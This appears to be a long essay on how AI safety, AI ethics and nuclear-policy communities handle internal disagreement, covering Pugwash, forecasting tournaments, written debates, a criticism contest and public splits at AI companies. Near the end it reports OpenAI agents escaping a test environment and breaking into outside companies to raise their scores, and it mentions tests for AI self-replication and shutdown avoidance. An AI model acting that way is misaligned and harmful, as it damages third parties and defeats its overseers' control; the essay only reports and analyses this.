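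Critical bridging comes closest to productive critique, because people both voice their objections and answer them. Confrontation can be useful too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that it may expose hidden assumptions, and that a compromise can let companies appear responsible without changing much. Coexistence is the easiest to mistake for success, because people are polite but don't have to answer each other's objections. Roytburg and Miller noticed this risk at the conference where they presented their work. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI had set up the conference to unite the two fields, but the call for papers still tended to put them in separate tracks.

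Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not count how often people behave in each of these ways, so the test has only a partial result. Safety and ethics researchers readily criticise each other, which is consistent with the view that distance makes criticism easier. There is much less evidence that either side changes its plans in response. This fits the experiments in which Australians took criticism better from other Australians than from foreigners, and it suggests that a shared fear is not enough to make someone an insider.

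### A trading zone

Even AI safety may be less unified than its critics assume. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science doctoral students, mapped co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95 percent of them belonged to one connected network, but university and company researchers formed separate clusters within it.

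Fewer than 10 percent of the authors had several affiliations, but they were heavily overrepresented among the people who linked these clusters, meaning those who most often lay on the shortest path between two others. Most authors with several affiliations had changed jobs in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities held the most central positions because the companies collaborated less with outsiders.

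The students describe AI safety as a trading zone, where institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy but stay independent. They also measured how strongly institutions preferred to work with others of the same type, and found a value of 0.087 on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means working only with their own type.

If the description is right, it is a mildly good sign for the group's judgement. People at a university and a company have different employers and different sources of error, so their mistakes may be less correlated than those of colleagues in one office. But people at different institutions can still share a funder, reading and friends, none of which the map records.

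The results are also provisional. The students posted them on a forum to ask whether their list of papers was right, and readers found problems. One thought 200 papers was far too few, and pointed out that a single training programme had contributed to about 185. He added that such programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, which could make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that trainees might also list their university instead of the programme. Another reader observed that the list reflected what certain well-known people and forums regard as essential reading. A sample of a field's most famous papers will tend to make the field look well connected.

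### Who criticises whom

A co-authorship map shows who has worked together, but co-authors may never have challenged one another. Two people who put their names on a paper with 40 others are linked even if they have never spoken. The map leaves out a ten-year argument on a forum between researchers who have never published together. Confrontation, disengagement and coexistence, three of the four ways of dealing with the other side, all look the same on the map because none of them produces a joint paper.

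Citations would show some of the missing exchanges, but a researcher may cite a paper either because she relies on it or because she thinks it is wrong, which is partly why the students who mapped the 200 papers decided against using them. Public comments would be more useful. Someone could collect the objections on a forum over several years, note whether each critic had worked with the author, and check which objections got replies and which led to corrections. That would test directly whether collaborators criticise each other more than strangers do, at least in public.

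The three collections of papers all concern AI, so they cannot show whether arms controllers and abolitionists work together more or less than safety and ethics researchers do. Co-authorship would also be a poor measure of collaboration in nuclear policy, where much of the work consists of briefings, testimony and campaigns. A map of those collaborations would have to include joint statements, shared panels, moves between employers, and meetings that leave no public record.

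## Meetings, contests and forecasting exercises designed to draw out disagreement

During the Cold War, scientists from rival states met in private to argue about nuclear weapons. More recently, organisers have paid forecasters to persuade one another about the risk of extinction, published long debates between AI researchers, and offered prizes for criticism of effective altruism. These exercises usually helped people find out what they disagreed about but seldom led them to agree.

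### The Pugwash conferences

In July 1957, two years after the Russell-Einstein Manifesto called for such a conference, 22 scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how the organisers built a regular series from this meeting. A small Continuing Committee chose whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation. Participants circulated papers beforehand and argued about them for three to five days. Afterwards, they could repeat what people had said, but not who had said it. The committee also set aside small rooms for private talks and arranged picnics, concerts and walks.

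Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who served as secretary general from 1959 to 1973, said the scientists came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves". This was hardly true of the Soviet participants, whose government picked people it considered reliable, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. Western scientists could criticise their governments more freely but had less influence over them, while a Soviet academician who changed his mind might be able to tell someone in the Kremlin.

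Kraft and Sachse call the scientists' supposed ability to set aside their loyalties a myth, but one that Pugwash needed. Participants engaged in national posturing at every conference. But the myth gave American and Russian scientists a reason to hear each other out, and some committee members became friends.

### An argument about missile defences

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union and the United States were both developing missiles to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. Some American scientists had concluded that such a defence would make war more likely. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on the problem at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964.

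The Americans feared that defences would speed up the arms race, because the cheapest way to counter a defence is to build more warheads. A country that expects a defence to stop half its missiles can build twice as many.

They also feared that defences would tempt a government to strike first in a crisis. Suppose each side has 200 missiles and a defence that can stop 50. If a country waits and the enemy fires all 200, 150 will get through. If it strikes first and destroys 140 of the enemy's missiles, only ten of the remaining 60 will get through. Without a defence, all 60 would. No government could expect its country to survive 60 missiles, but a frightened one might decide it could bear ten.

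American scientists also told their Soviet colleagues in 1964 that defences would not work against a determined adversary, according to von Hippel (1989) in *Arms Control Physics*. The other two arguments can still hold, because a government cannot be sure that the other side's defence will fail and may build more missiles in case it works.

According to British Pugwash (2025), the eminent Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov argued at Udaipur that his country should have defences. He met American scientists informally several more times that year, and two of them later recalled that he had become much more sympathetic to their view. They had been trying to persuade him, so they were not neutral judges. A 1967 conference provides firmer evidence. A leading Soviet scientist spoke there in favour of limiting defences, and a military official from the same delegation spoke against it. Soviet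 delegates had good reason to avoid disagreeing in front of foreigners, so the scientist probably meant what he said.

The Soviet government took longer to change its position. At a meeting with President Johnson in June 1967, the Soviet prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, rejected the idea that defensive weapons were the problem. Five years later, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites. They reduced the limit to one in 1974.

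The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet scientists helped bring about this change. They had learned the case against defences from Americans they trusted, they had access to the leadership, and Soviet officials later used the same reasoning. Emanuel Adler had made a related point in 1992, calling Pugwash a "switchboard" that connected people across the Cold War divide. In a 1972 report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Millionshchikov listed the treaty among the agreements that grew out of Pugwash proposals, though he had an interest in saying so.

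But almost no record survives of what the scientists told Soviet leaders. Those leaders also heard the argument from American officials, wanted an agreement to improve relations, and had reason to doubt that their own defences would work. If they had already decided the technology was not worth pursuing, they gave up little by limiting it and might have signed regardless of what the scientists said. Evangelista thinks these other motives were not enough to explain the agreement. Still, the evidence that Pugwash changed Soviet policy is weaker than the good evidence that it changed some scientists' minds.

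Persuasion also went mostly one way. The Americans had worked out their view before they came to Udaipur, and there is little sign that Soviet scientists changed it. Pugwash did sometimes produce ideas that neither side had brought. At a 1962 meeting, American and Soviet scientists developed a plan for sealed "black boxes" that would record earthquakes to help detect secret nuclear tests. British Pugwash says the meeting had some influence on the 1963 test ban. But the boxes would have been most useful for detecting underground tests, which the governments left out of the ban because they could not agree on how to check for them.

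### What the rules kept out

Only invited participants could voice disagreement at Pugwash, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. The committee rejected proposals to register as a formal organisation, partly to keep its freedom to act. By the early 1960s it found Bertrand Russell, the chemist Linus Pauling and the physicist Leo Szilard troublesome, for different reasons, and all three became less involved. Very few women took part. The Chinese government sent no scientists between 1960 and 1985, and NATO countries' travel restrictions kept East German scientists away from a 1962 conference in London. The East Germans began to correspond with West German colleagues instead, which helped to create a Pugwash study group on European security.

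Participants spoke in confidence, but the conferences also issued public statements, which caused trouble. In a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), the historian Paul Rubinson describes a quarrel after the 1964 conference at Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia. The committee reported that one working group had unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, an ambassador who dealt with Soviet affairs, complained to the physicist Bernard Feld that the conference had endorsed Soviet policies. Feld replied that the chance to talk was worth giving the Soviet side a small propaganda advantage.

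At the next conference, in Venice in 1965, Feld nevertheless took "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than usual, as he told a colleague, because he believed Washington was testing the group. Thompson complained again. In 1967 Steven Muller, a political scientist at Cornell, suggested keeping polemics to the full session so that the working groups could discuss their papers in peace. Participants could speak frankly as long as nobody outside the room would hold them responsible for what they said. A joint statement made every American there partly responsible for its wording, which made Feld more cautious.

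The committee's methods also suited arms controllers better than disarmers. Russell and Pauling campaigned in public, but the committee wanted to pass detailed proposals quietly to governments, which were more likely to listen to a plan for inspecting test sites than to a demand that they give up their weapons. Arms controllers could also welcome the missile treaty's aim of preserving each side's ability to destroy the other in retaliation, which disarmers could not accept.

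Pugwash never formally chose between the two aims. Its 1962 conference called full disarmament "realistic and urgent" while its working groups studied more limited measures. In 1993 Rotblat and two colleagues edited a Pugwash book that asked whether a world without nuclear weapons was desirable and feasible. When Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, the Nobel Committee praised them for working to reduce the role of nuclear arms and, in the longer run, to eliminate such arms. It is hard to say how openly members argued about this. The rule that let people speak freely left historians with few records of what they said, and the minutes of Pugwash's committee are usually little more than a list of topics.

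### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to create disagreement that it could measure. Of the 169 participants, 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over a year or two. About 42 percent of the experts said they had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, so many of the experts belonged to a community that already took these risks seriously.

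The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and revised their forecasts again.

Because the organisers could not pay forecasters in 2100 for being right about extinction, they rewarded accuracy on questions that would soon have answers. For distant questions, they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also describes an incentive to write "persuasive rationales that boosted the predictive accuracy of others' forecasts", which meant that participants would gain nothing by persuading others of something wrong.

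The median forecasts were still far apart at the end. In the table, a catastrophe means at least a tenth of humanity dying within five years, and extinction includes cases where fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

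The experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. They put the risk from nuclear war at half a percent, more than seven times the superforecasters' estimate. In relative terms, the two groups disagreed about as much over nuclear war as over AI, but the dispute over AI attracted more attention because a 3 percent risk is more frightening and harder to overlook.

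Few people changed their minds much, despite four months of discussion and a financial incentive to be persuasive. Each side had a plausible excuse for discounting the other. Superforecasters could point out that people who already fear a danger are more likely to become experts on it. Experts could answer that skill at predicting next year's events may not help much with the next 78 years. Neither excuse depends on what the other side argues about AI or nuclear war, which may be one reason further argument had so little effect.

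By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given the AI results that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. For example, AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and experts at 8.6 percent.

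These results are a reason to trust the superforecasters less about how fast AI will improve. They are much weaker evidence against their extinction forecasts, because extinction also depends on whether capable systems will have dangerous goals and whether people will be able to stop them. The AI results are also not independent, since anyone who underestimated progress in general would have missed most of them.

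### The adversarial collaboration

The institute then set out to learn why people disagreed so strongly about AI. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Rosenberg and six colleagues reported the results in 2024.

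At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1 percent. By the end, the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Many participants said their changes were unrelated to the arguments. Some of the small drop among the concerned group may have been chance, because the organisers had chosen people with extreme views. Extreme estimates tend to become less extreme when people repeat them.

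The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that neither a lack of information nor a lack of contact with other views could explain the disagreement. The result is stronger evidence against a simple misunderstanding than against a lack of information, because someone who has thought about AI risk for ten years may know many things that she cannot pass on in 31 hours.

Participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their beliefs, and wanted ones that would be settled by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR's testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated that the answer would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap.

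An invented example shows why such a question may settle little. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 20 percent and thinks METR has an even chance of finding the ability. She would raise her estimate to 28 percent if METR found it and lower it to 12 percent otherwise. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.12 percent and thinks METR has a one in four chance of finding the ability. He would move to 0.3 percent if it did and 0.06 percent otherwise. If METR finds the ability, both become more worried, but the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to nearly 28. If METR does not find it, the gap shrinks to about 12 points. Both are reasoning consistently, because each person's two possible estimates, weighted by how likely that person thinks each is, average out to their current one.

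Such questions were also hard to word. One test proposed in Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* required an AI system to break into secure private computers and run across them without a central point. One reader thought this was much harder than the other tests and would take a team of human engineers. If an AI system passed the easier tests but failed this one, the two sides could still argue about whether it had the ability they were worried about.

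The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. When the organisers asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent. They differed most on timing. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

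Concerned and sceptical participants also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The concerned participants thought it natural that something far more capable than humans would displace them, and wanted to know what would prevent it. The sceptics thought extinction was an extraordinary claim that needed strong evidence. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot knowingly go on giving different probabilities if they started from the same assumptions and both reason perfectly. People rarely meet these conditions, but the conditions suggest possible causes when a dispute survives months of honest debate. In this case, the two groups seem to have started from different assumptions. The subtitle of the version published as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

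### Debates in writing

AI researchers had already tried something similar among themselves. From November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a series of conversations between Eliezer Yudkowsky and people who agreed that AI was dangerous but thought him too pessimistic. They mostly talked in an online chat, and Nate Soares moderated some of the discussions. The published text stayed close to the original exchanges.

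Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI system could be capable enough to help humanity through the danger without being dangerous itself. Yudkowsky thought any system that could find plans that work in the real world would be hard to keep from pursuing its own goals. Ngo thought some useful systems, such as ones that develop scientific theories, might do this much less. Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed how sudden the arrival of powerful AI would be. Christiano expected a fairly smooth acceleration that people would see first in the economy, while Yudkowsky thought the most important changes could come with little warning.

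Yudkowsky and both of his opponents kept their main positions. He and Christiano had great trouble finding anything to bet on, because their predictions for the next few years were so similar. They settled on the Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano put the chance that AI would win gold by 2025 below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent.

The result favoured Yudkowsky, but only modestly. He had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had, which is a reason to double the odds that Yudkowsky's general picture is the better one. A reader who had put those odds at one to four would now put them at one to two, and would still think Christiano more likely to be right. If no system had won gold, the odds would have moved in Christiano's favour by only about a tenth (0.92 divided by 0.84). The bet was useful because the two men had agreed on how to interpret it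 before they knew the result.

The participants also lost little by taking part in these conversations. They were well-known researchers who treated disagreement as part of their work, and they all kept their standing. A student could learn from the conversations which parts of Yudkowsky's view his peers rejected, but not whether people would be as patient with her if she made the same objections.

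### The criticism contest

In 2022, effective altruists offered money to their critics through the Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, whose name borrows the military term for a team that plays the enemy. The contest attracted 341 entries by its September deadline, and the judges awarded $120,000 to 31 of them. One of the main prizes went to Alex Bates's work on how the charity evaluator GiveWell calculates the value of a donation. Another went to Jennifer Lin's review of an influential method for forecasting when powerful AI will arrive.

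The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected while the contest was still open. He thought the organizers had taken the movement's basic assumptions for granted in the guidelines and had asked critics to help it do better on its own terms. Someone who rejected those assumptions would have to write for judges who held them. Such a contest could attract hundreds of corrections to calculations while leaving people in the movement feeling that they had heard every objection.

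Scott Alexander, another blogger sympathetic to the movement, answered that the danger was nearly the opposite. Members of a profession or movement often enjoy sweeping attacks on its foundations, because these don't require anyone to do anything specific. A claim that a particular calculation is wrong, or that a particular person acted badly, can embarrass somebody and force a decision. The list of winners gives some support to both men's views. Two of the main prizes went to technical reviews, but the judges also rewarded Lukas Gloor's essay on population ethics, which challenged a common way of thinking about the value of future lives.

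The contest's effects are harder to identify. GiveWell ran its own "Change Our Mind" contest that autumn and has since written more about uncertainty in its estimates, but the earlier contest may not have prompted either, since other people had raised similar problems and GiveWell had invited criticism for years. In November 2022, two months after the contest closed, Sam Bankman-Fried's company collapsed and the movement lost one of its largest donors. One contest essay had warned members that relying on such donors creates conflicts of interest. It did not predict the fraud, and it does not seem to have changed how members dealt with Bankman-Fried.

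Prize money can compensate critics for their time, but not easily for the loss of friends and collaborators that Cremer and Kemp reported.

### Separating quality from agreement

On many forums, readers use the same vote to show that they agree with a comment or that they think it is worth reading. A good argument for an unpopular view can therefore be ranked too low for many people to see. In June 2022, LessWrong added a separate vote for agreement. This vote doesn't affect how prominently a comment appears, so readers can use the ordinary vote to promote an objection even if they think it is mistaken.

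Separate votes on quality and agreement are an easy way to make one kind of criticism safer, since an author can learn that readers disagreed with her without concluding that they wanted her to leave. But the same readers cast both votes, and they may sincerely find arguments for their own side better written. Established users' votes also count for more, so the totals may give too much weight to the people whose views a newcomer most needs to challenge.

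To learn whether the change worked, someone would have to compare unpopular comments from before and after June 2022 to see whether the later ones got more replies and whether their authors were more likely to post again. A high quality score with a low agreement score shows only that readers tolerated a comment, and they may not have replied to it.

### How the designs compare

The table applies the four questions about productive critique to each exercise.

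| Exercise | Who could object? | Did others have to answer? | What changed? | What did critics risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash | People the committee invited | Yes, in working groups | Some Soviet scientists' views, and perhaps policy | Trouble with their governments, or no further invitation |
| Persuasion tournament | All 169 participants | Teams discussed forecasts, with rewards for good reasons | Few forecasts moved much | Little |
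| Adversarial collaboration | 22 people chosen because they disagreed | Yes, for eight weeks | Forecasts hardly moved | Little |
| 2021 conversations | Prominent researchers | Yes, in public | A few points became clearer | Little |
| Criticism contest | Anyone | No, but judges had to read the entries | Perhaps some details of GiveWell's methods | Depended on whom they criticised |
| Agreement voting | Any user | No | Unknown | Less than under a single vote |

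Pugwash has the best claim to have changed minds, though its participants ran the greatest risks. One explanation is that the scientists kept meeting. An American who failed to convince Millionshchikov in January could try again in the summer, when they knew each other better. The forecasters, by contrast, mostly worked with strangers for a few weeks or months. This would fit the view that a shared cause makes criticism useful, at least when people have time to build trust.

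The subject may matter just as much. Whether a missile defence would provoke the other side to build more missiles is a narrow question. Physicists could work through much of it on paper, and governments had to decide what to build. The forecasters had to give a single number for everything that might happen over most of a century, and no decision depended on it. A fairer test of the forecasting exercises would ask both sides about one decision, such as whether a company should release a particular model.

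### Explaining a disagreement and ending it

An exercise can explain a disagreement without reducing it. The adversarial collaboration barely moved the two groups' medians, but it made real progress in clarifying where they differed. It showed that most of the sceptics expected AI to become very powerful, which an outsider might not have guessed. They differed from the concerned group mainly about how soon this would matter and which side bore the burden of proof. Another demonstration of what AI can do may therefore impress both sides without bringing their views closer.

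Agreement is also a poor measure of success. The 169 forecasters could have converged because the shyer half gave in, and their agreement would then have been less informative than their disagreement, because shared errors don't cancel out when forecasts are combined. For that reason, the organisers had to reward accuracy as well as persuasion. The oldest of these disputes, over missile defences, continues. The United States left the 1972 treaty limiting them in 2002, and its government now wants a much larger defence. Scientists who oppose it still use the arguments that Ruina and Gell-Mann took to Udaipur.

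People who know why they disagree can sometimes still act together. A sceptic who expects trouble in 2450 and a pessimist who expects it in 2045 will not support the same emergency measures. But both could want METR to test new models, because each has said in advance how they would interpret the results.

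## Public splits among people worried about AI

Unlike forecasters who disagree about extinction, people who disagree about what an AI company should do may have to decide whether to keep working for it. Several such disputes have become public since 2020, and most are about whether someone who fears AI should help build it, the question that divided Carlsmith and Reichstadter.

### Leaving OpenAI to found Anthropic

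OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose founders worried that a careless developer might build powerful AI first. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building such a system before it did, and to help that project.

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI and helped build its early language models. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several former colleagues, including his sister Daniela. They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about who could be trusted to build large models. They did not object to building such models, and went on to do so at Anthropic. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. He denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was the reason he left. Outsiders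 still know little about what objections he raised before leaving, or how OpenAI's leaders answered them.

The departures gave OpenAI a rival, Anthropic, and its later dissenters somewhere to go. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable systems, resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that safety had come second to products. He joined Anthropic the same month. Hirschman warned that an organisation may lose its most demanding members when leaving is easy, and Anthropic made it much easier to leave OpenAI. Anthropic's existence may also have made OpenAI's managers more anxious to keep the critics who remained.

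### A book for the general public

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems by training them, and so cannot choose the goals the systems end up with. They expect that a system far more capable than people would pursue its own odd goals and take the resources people need to live. They therefore want governments to agree to halt this work everywhere and to monitor the most advanced chips.

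Many of the book's critics were also afraid of AI. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, thought the first two parts were the best available introduction for a general audience. He disliked the last part and did not accept the thesis, but still recommended the book. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, was more disappointed. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares relied too heavily on an analogy with human evolution and had not dealt with criticisms of their older work. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, objected that their argument assumes, with little defence, that AI will improve so abruptly that nothing learned from weaker systems will help with stronger ones. Christiano had disputed the same assumption with Yudkowsky in the 2021 conversations.

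No one had to resign over the disagreement about the book. Shlegeris could separate two questions that Benford's activists often argued about together: whether a message is right and whether it will reach the public. But Yudkowsky and Soares kept their main position, and the reviewers did not adopt it.

A few weeks after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement that more of the critics could accept, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten could sign it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* (2025), over 50,000 people signed its call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely.

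### From Epoch to Mechanize

Epoch AI is a research institute that measures and forecasts progress in AI. In April 2025 three of its researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that would sell training material to help AI systems do human jobs. Effective altruists were angry, partly because Open Philanthropy had given Epoch millions of dollars in the belief that better forecasts would make AI safer.

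One critic accused the founders of damaging a common resource. The critic argued that forecasting organisations need to employ people with varied opinions and receive information freely from outsiders, and that both become harder if employees may use what they learn to speed up AI. Barnett replied that faster progress would bring medical and economic benefits to people alive today, without predictable long-term harm large enough to outweigh them. Readers downvoted his comment to a negative score. Another user, who was also unpersuaded, asked them to use the separate disagreement vote instead so that people could still see his defence.

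There is little sign that the founders had abandoned a fear they once held. Barnett had argued for years that people exaggerated the danger, and one of his co-founders expected human-level AI to take 30 or 40 years. Their critics had assumed that people who worked on the same questions, with money from the same funder, wanted the same thing. The disagreement concerned goals as well as methods, and it came out only when the three founders had to choose what to do next.

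The critic then suggested that Epoch could hire people with any opinion about AI if they accepted some rules of conduct, much as journalists of all parties agree not to take bribes. Someone answered that a rule strong enough to have stopped Mechanize would drive away the nonconformists Epoch needed. Another reader pointed out that people who are optimistic about AI can find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic, so money may distort a field's opinions even if everyone is honest.

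The dispute had little effect visible to outsiders. The critic wanted a rival to Epoch, and an Epoch employee replied that several already existed and that more would be welcome. The critic also admitted that he still turned to Epoch first for many kinds of data. Someone else praised Epoch for having its own intellectual culture, because opinions about advanced AI seemed suspiciously correlated elsewhere.

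### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The promise reassured people who were uneasy about the company, because it meant that Anthropic would stop competing before taking a risk it could not control.

Other people were working out how several companies could keep such a promise together. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a developer that finds dangerous capabilities in a model stops work and tells the others, who stop related work too. They resume only once they have adequate precautions. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom thought companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the experts could agree with this without deciding whether a company should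 pause alone while its rivals carried on.

Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 so that it would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while others raced ahead would not help anyone. The company argued that if careful developers paused and careless ones did not, the careless ones would set the pace. It replaced its promise to pause with a commitment to publish safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models.

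Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that danger could now rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Transformer's headline was "The end of voluntary pauses". Critics could also ask what Anthropic had learned since 2023, because it already had competitors when it made the promise. The best defence of the change is that a company should not advertise a promise it no longer intends to keep. That is a good reason to withdraw the promise, but doing so also makes it reasonable for people to discount the company's next one.

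### The case for working inside

Amodei defended his strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argued that several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so no one person's refusal will prevent it, and that the size of the risk depends heavily on how carefully they build it. He also argued that a careful company can publish its safety methods for others to copy and show that caution does not ruin a business.

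When a recruit joins his company because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks her to tell the companies she turned down that this was why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own observation, and he has a strong incentive to notice the successes. He also concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

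Insiders also share Carlsmith's wish to study the newest models, and the companies decide who gets access to them.

### The case for campaigning to stop

The opponents answer that a careful company makes a reckless activity look respectable. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), the commentator Liron Shapira accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried, but accuses the company of "tractability washing". He means that when worried people build AI, others can conclude that the problem must be manageable.

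In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading on safety by leading on capability, because it gives rivals a reason to copy the company in both. If the best safety practices are still far from good enough, he thinks spreading them doesn't justify also encouraging rivals to advance capability.

Campaigners also doubt that insiders can object when it matters most. An employee can win many small arguments about testing but still lose the one about whether to train the next model. Anyone who joined Anthropic because of its promise to pause might have felt this in February 2026. Campaigners have no shares to lose and can ask for what they think is necessary, but they usually cannot see what the company is doing, and their demands fail if governments ignore them.

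Some people accept parts of both arguments. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and was debating Shapira, thought that Anthropic was well placed to deal with the problem but that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

### How hard the technical problem is

If careful work could cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 2, a worried person would have a strong reason to help a careful company stay ahead. If it could only cut the chance from 95 percent to 90, the same person should put most of her effort into stopping everyone, including the careful company.

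Amodei's estimate must be closer to the first pair of figures, since he writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out in time.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei urged people to avoid "doomerism", which he said includes the false and self-fulfilling belief that doom is inevitable. He also thought that pessimists rely on a hidden assumption that an AI system will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A reader of the LessWrong post *On the Adolescence of Technology* replied that the pessimists had openly argued for this claim at length rather than assuming it.

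Events have not yet settled the question. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score higher. Pessimists can point out that nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, while optimists can answer that the damage was small and that OpenAI can fix the faults in its supervision. The two sides should differ in their predictions about future incidents. If the problem is mainly one of careful engineering, such incidents should become rarer at companies that work hard to prevent them, even as their models improve.

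### Whether companies restrain one another

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. The table shows what one company gains in each case, in invented units.

| The company's choice | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if it mainly wants to win | 4 | 1 |
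| Race, if it mainly fears an accident | 2 | 1 |

A company that mainly wants to win gains one unit by racing, whether or not its rival races, so it faces a prisoner's dilemma. It would race even if it learned that its rival had slowed down, but a fine of more than one unit for racing would change its choice. A company that mainly fears an accident would rather slow down if its rival does. With these numbers, it should slow down if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, so trustworthy information about its rival's plans would help it more than a fine would.

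Companies that would keep their promises to rivals are hard to tell apart from those that would break them, because both kinds race when they distrust each other. Amodei's proposals would help with both. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as employees, so that rivals can believe one another's promises, and he wants laws for companies that would break theirs.

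AI companies do imitate each other to some extent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a policy like Anthropic's within about eight months of Anthropic doing so. But companies also copy each other's exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without similar ones, and ten months later Anthropic made its pause depend on its competitors too. On the day Amodei announced the commitment to embedded evaluators, OpenAI promised to match it. By December, according to Mowshowitz, neither company was giving evaluators as much access as employees have, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

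### Whether anyone could enforce a halt

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he does not want to give up its benefits. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to slow down considerably. He also wants Amodei to answer Scott Alexander's question about whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei would, his disagreement with the campaigners is about enforcement; otherwise it is about how dangerous AI is or how much its benefits are worth.

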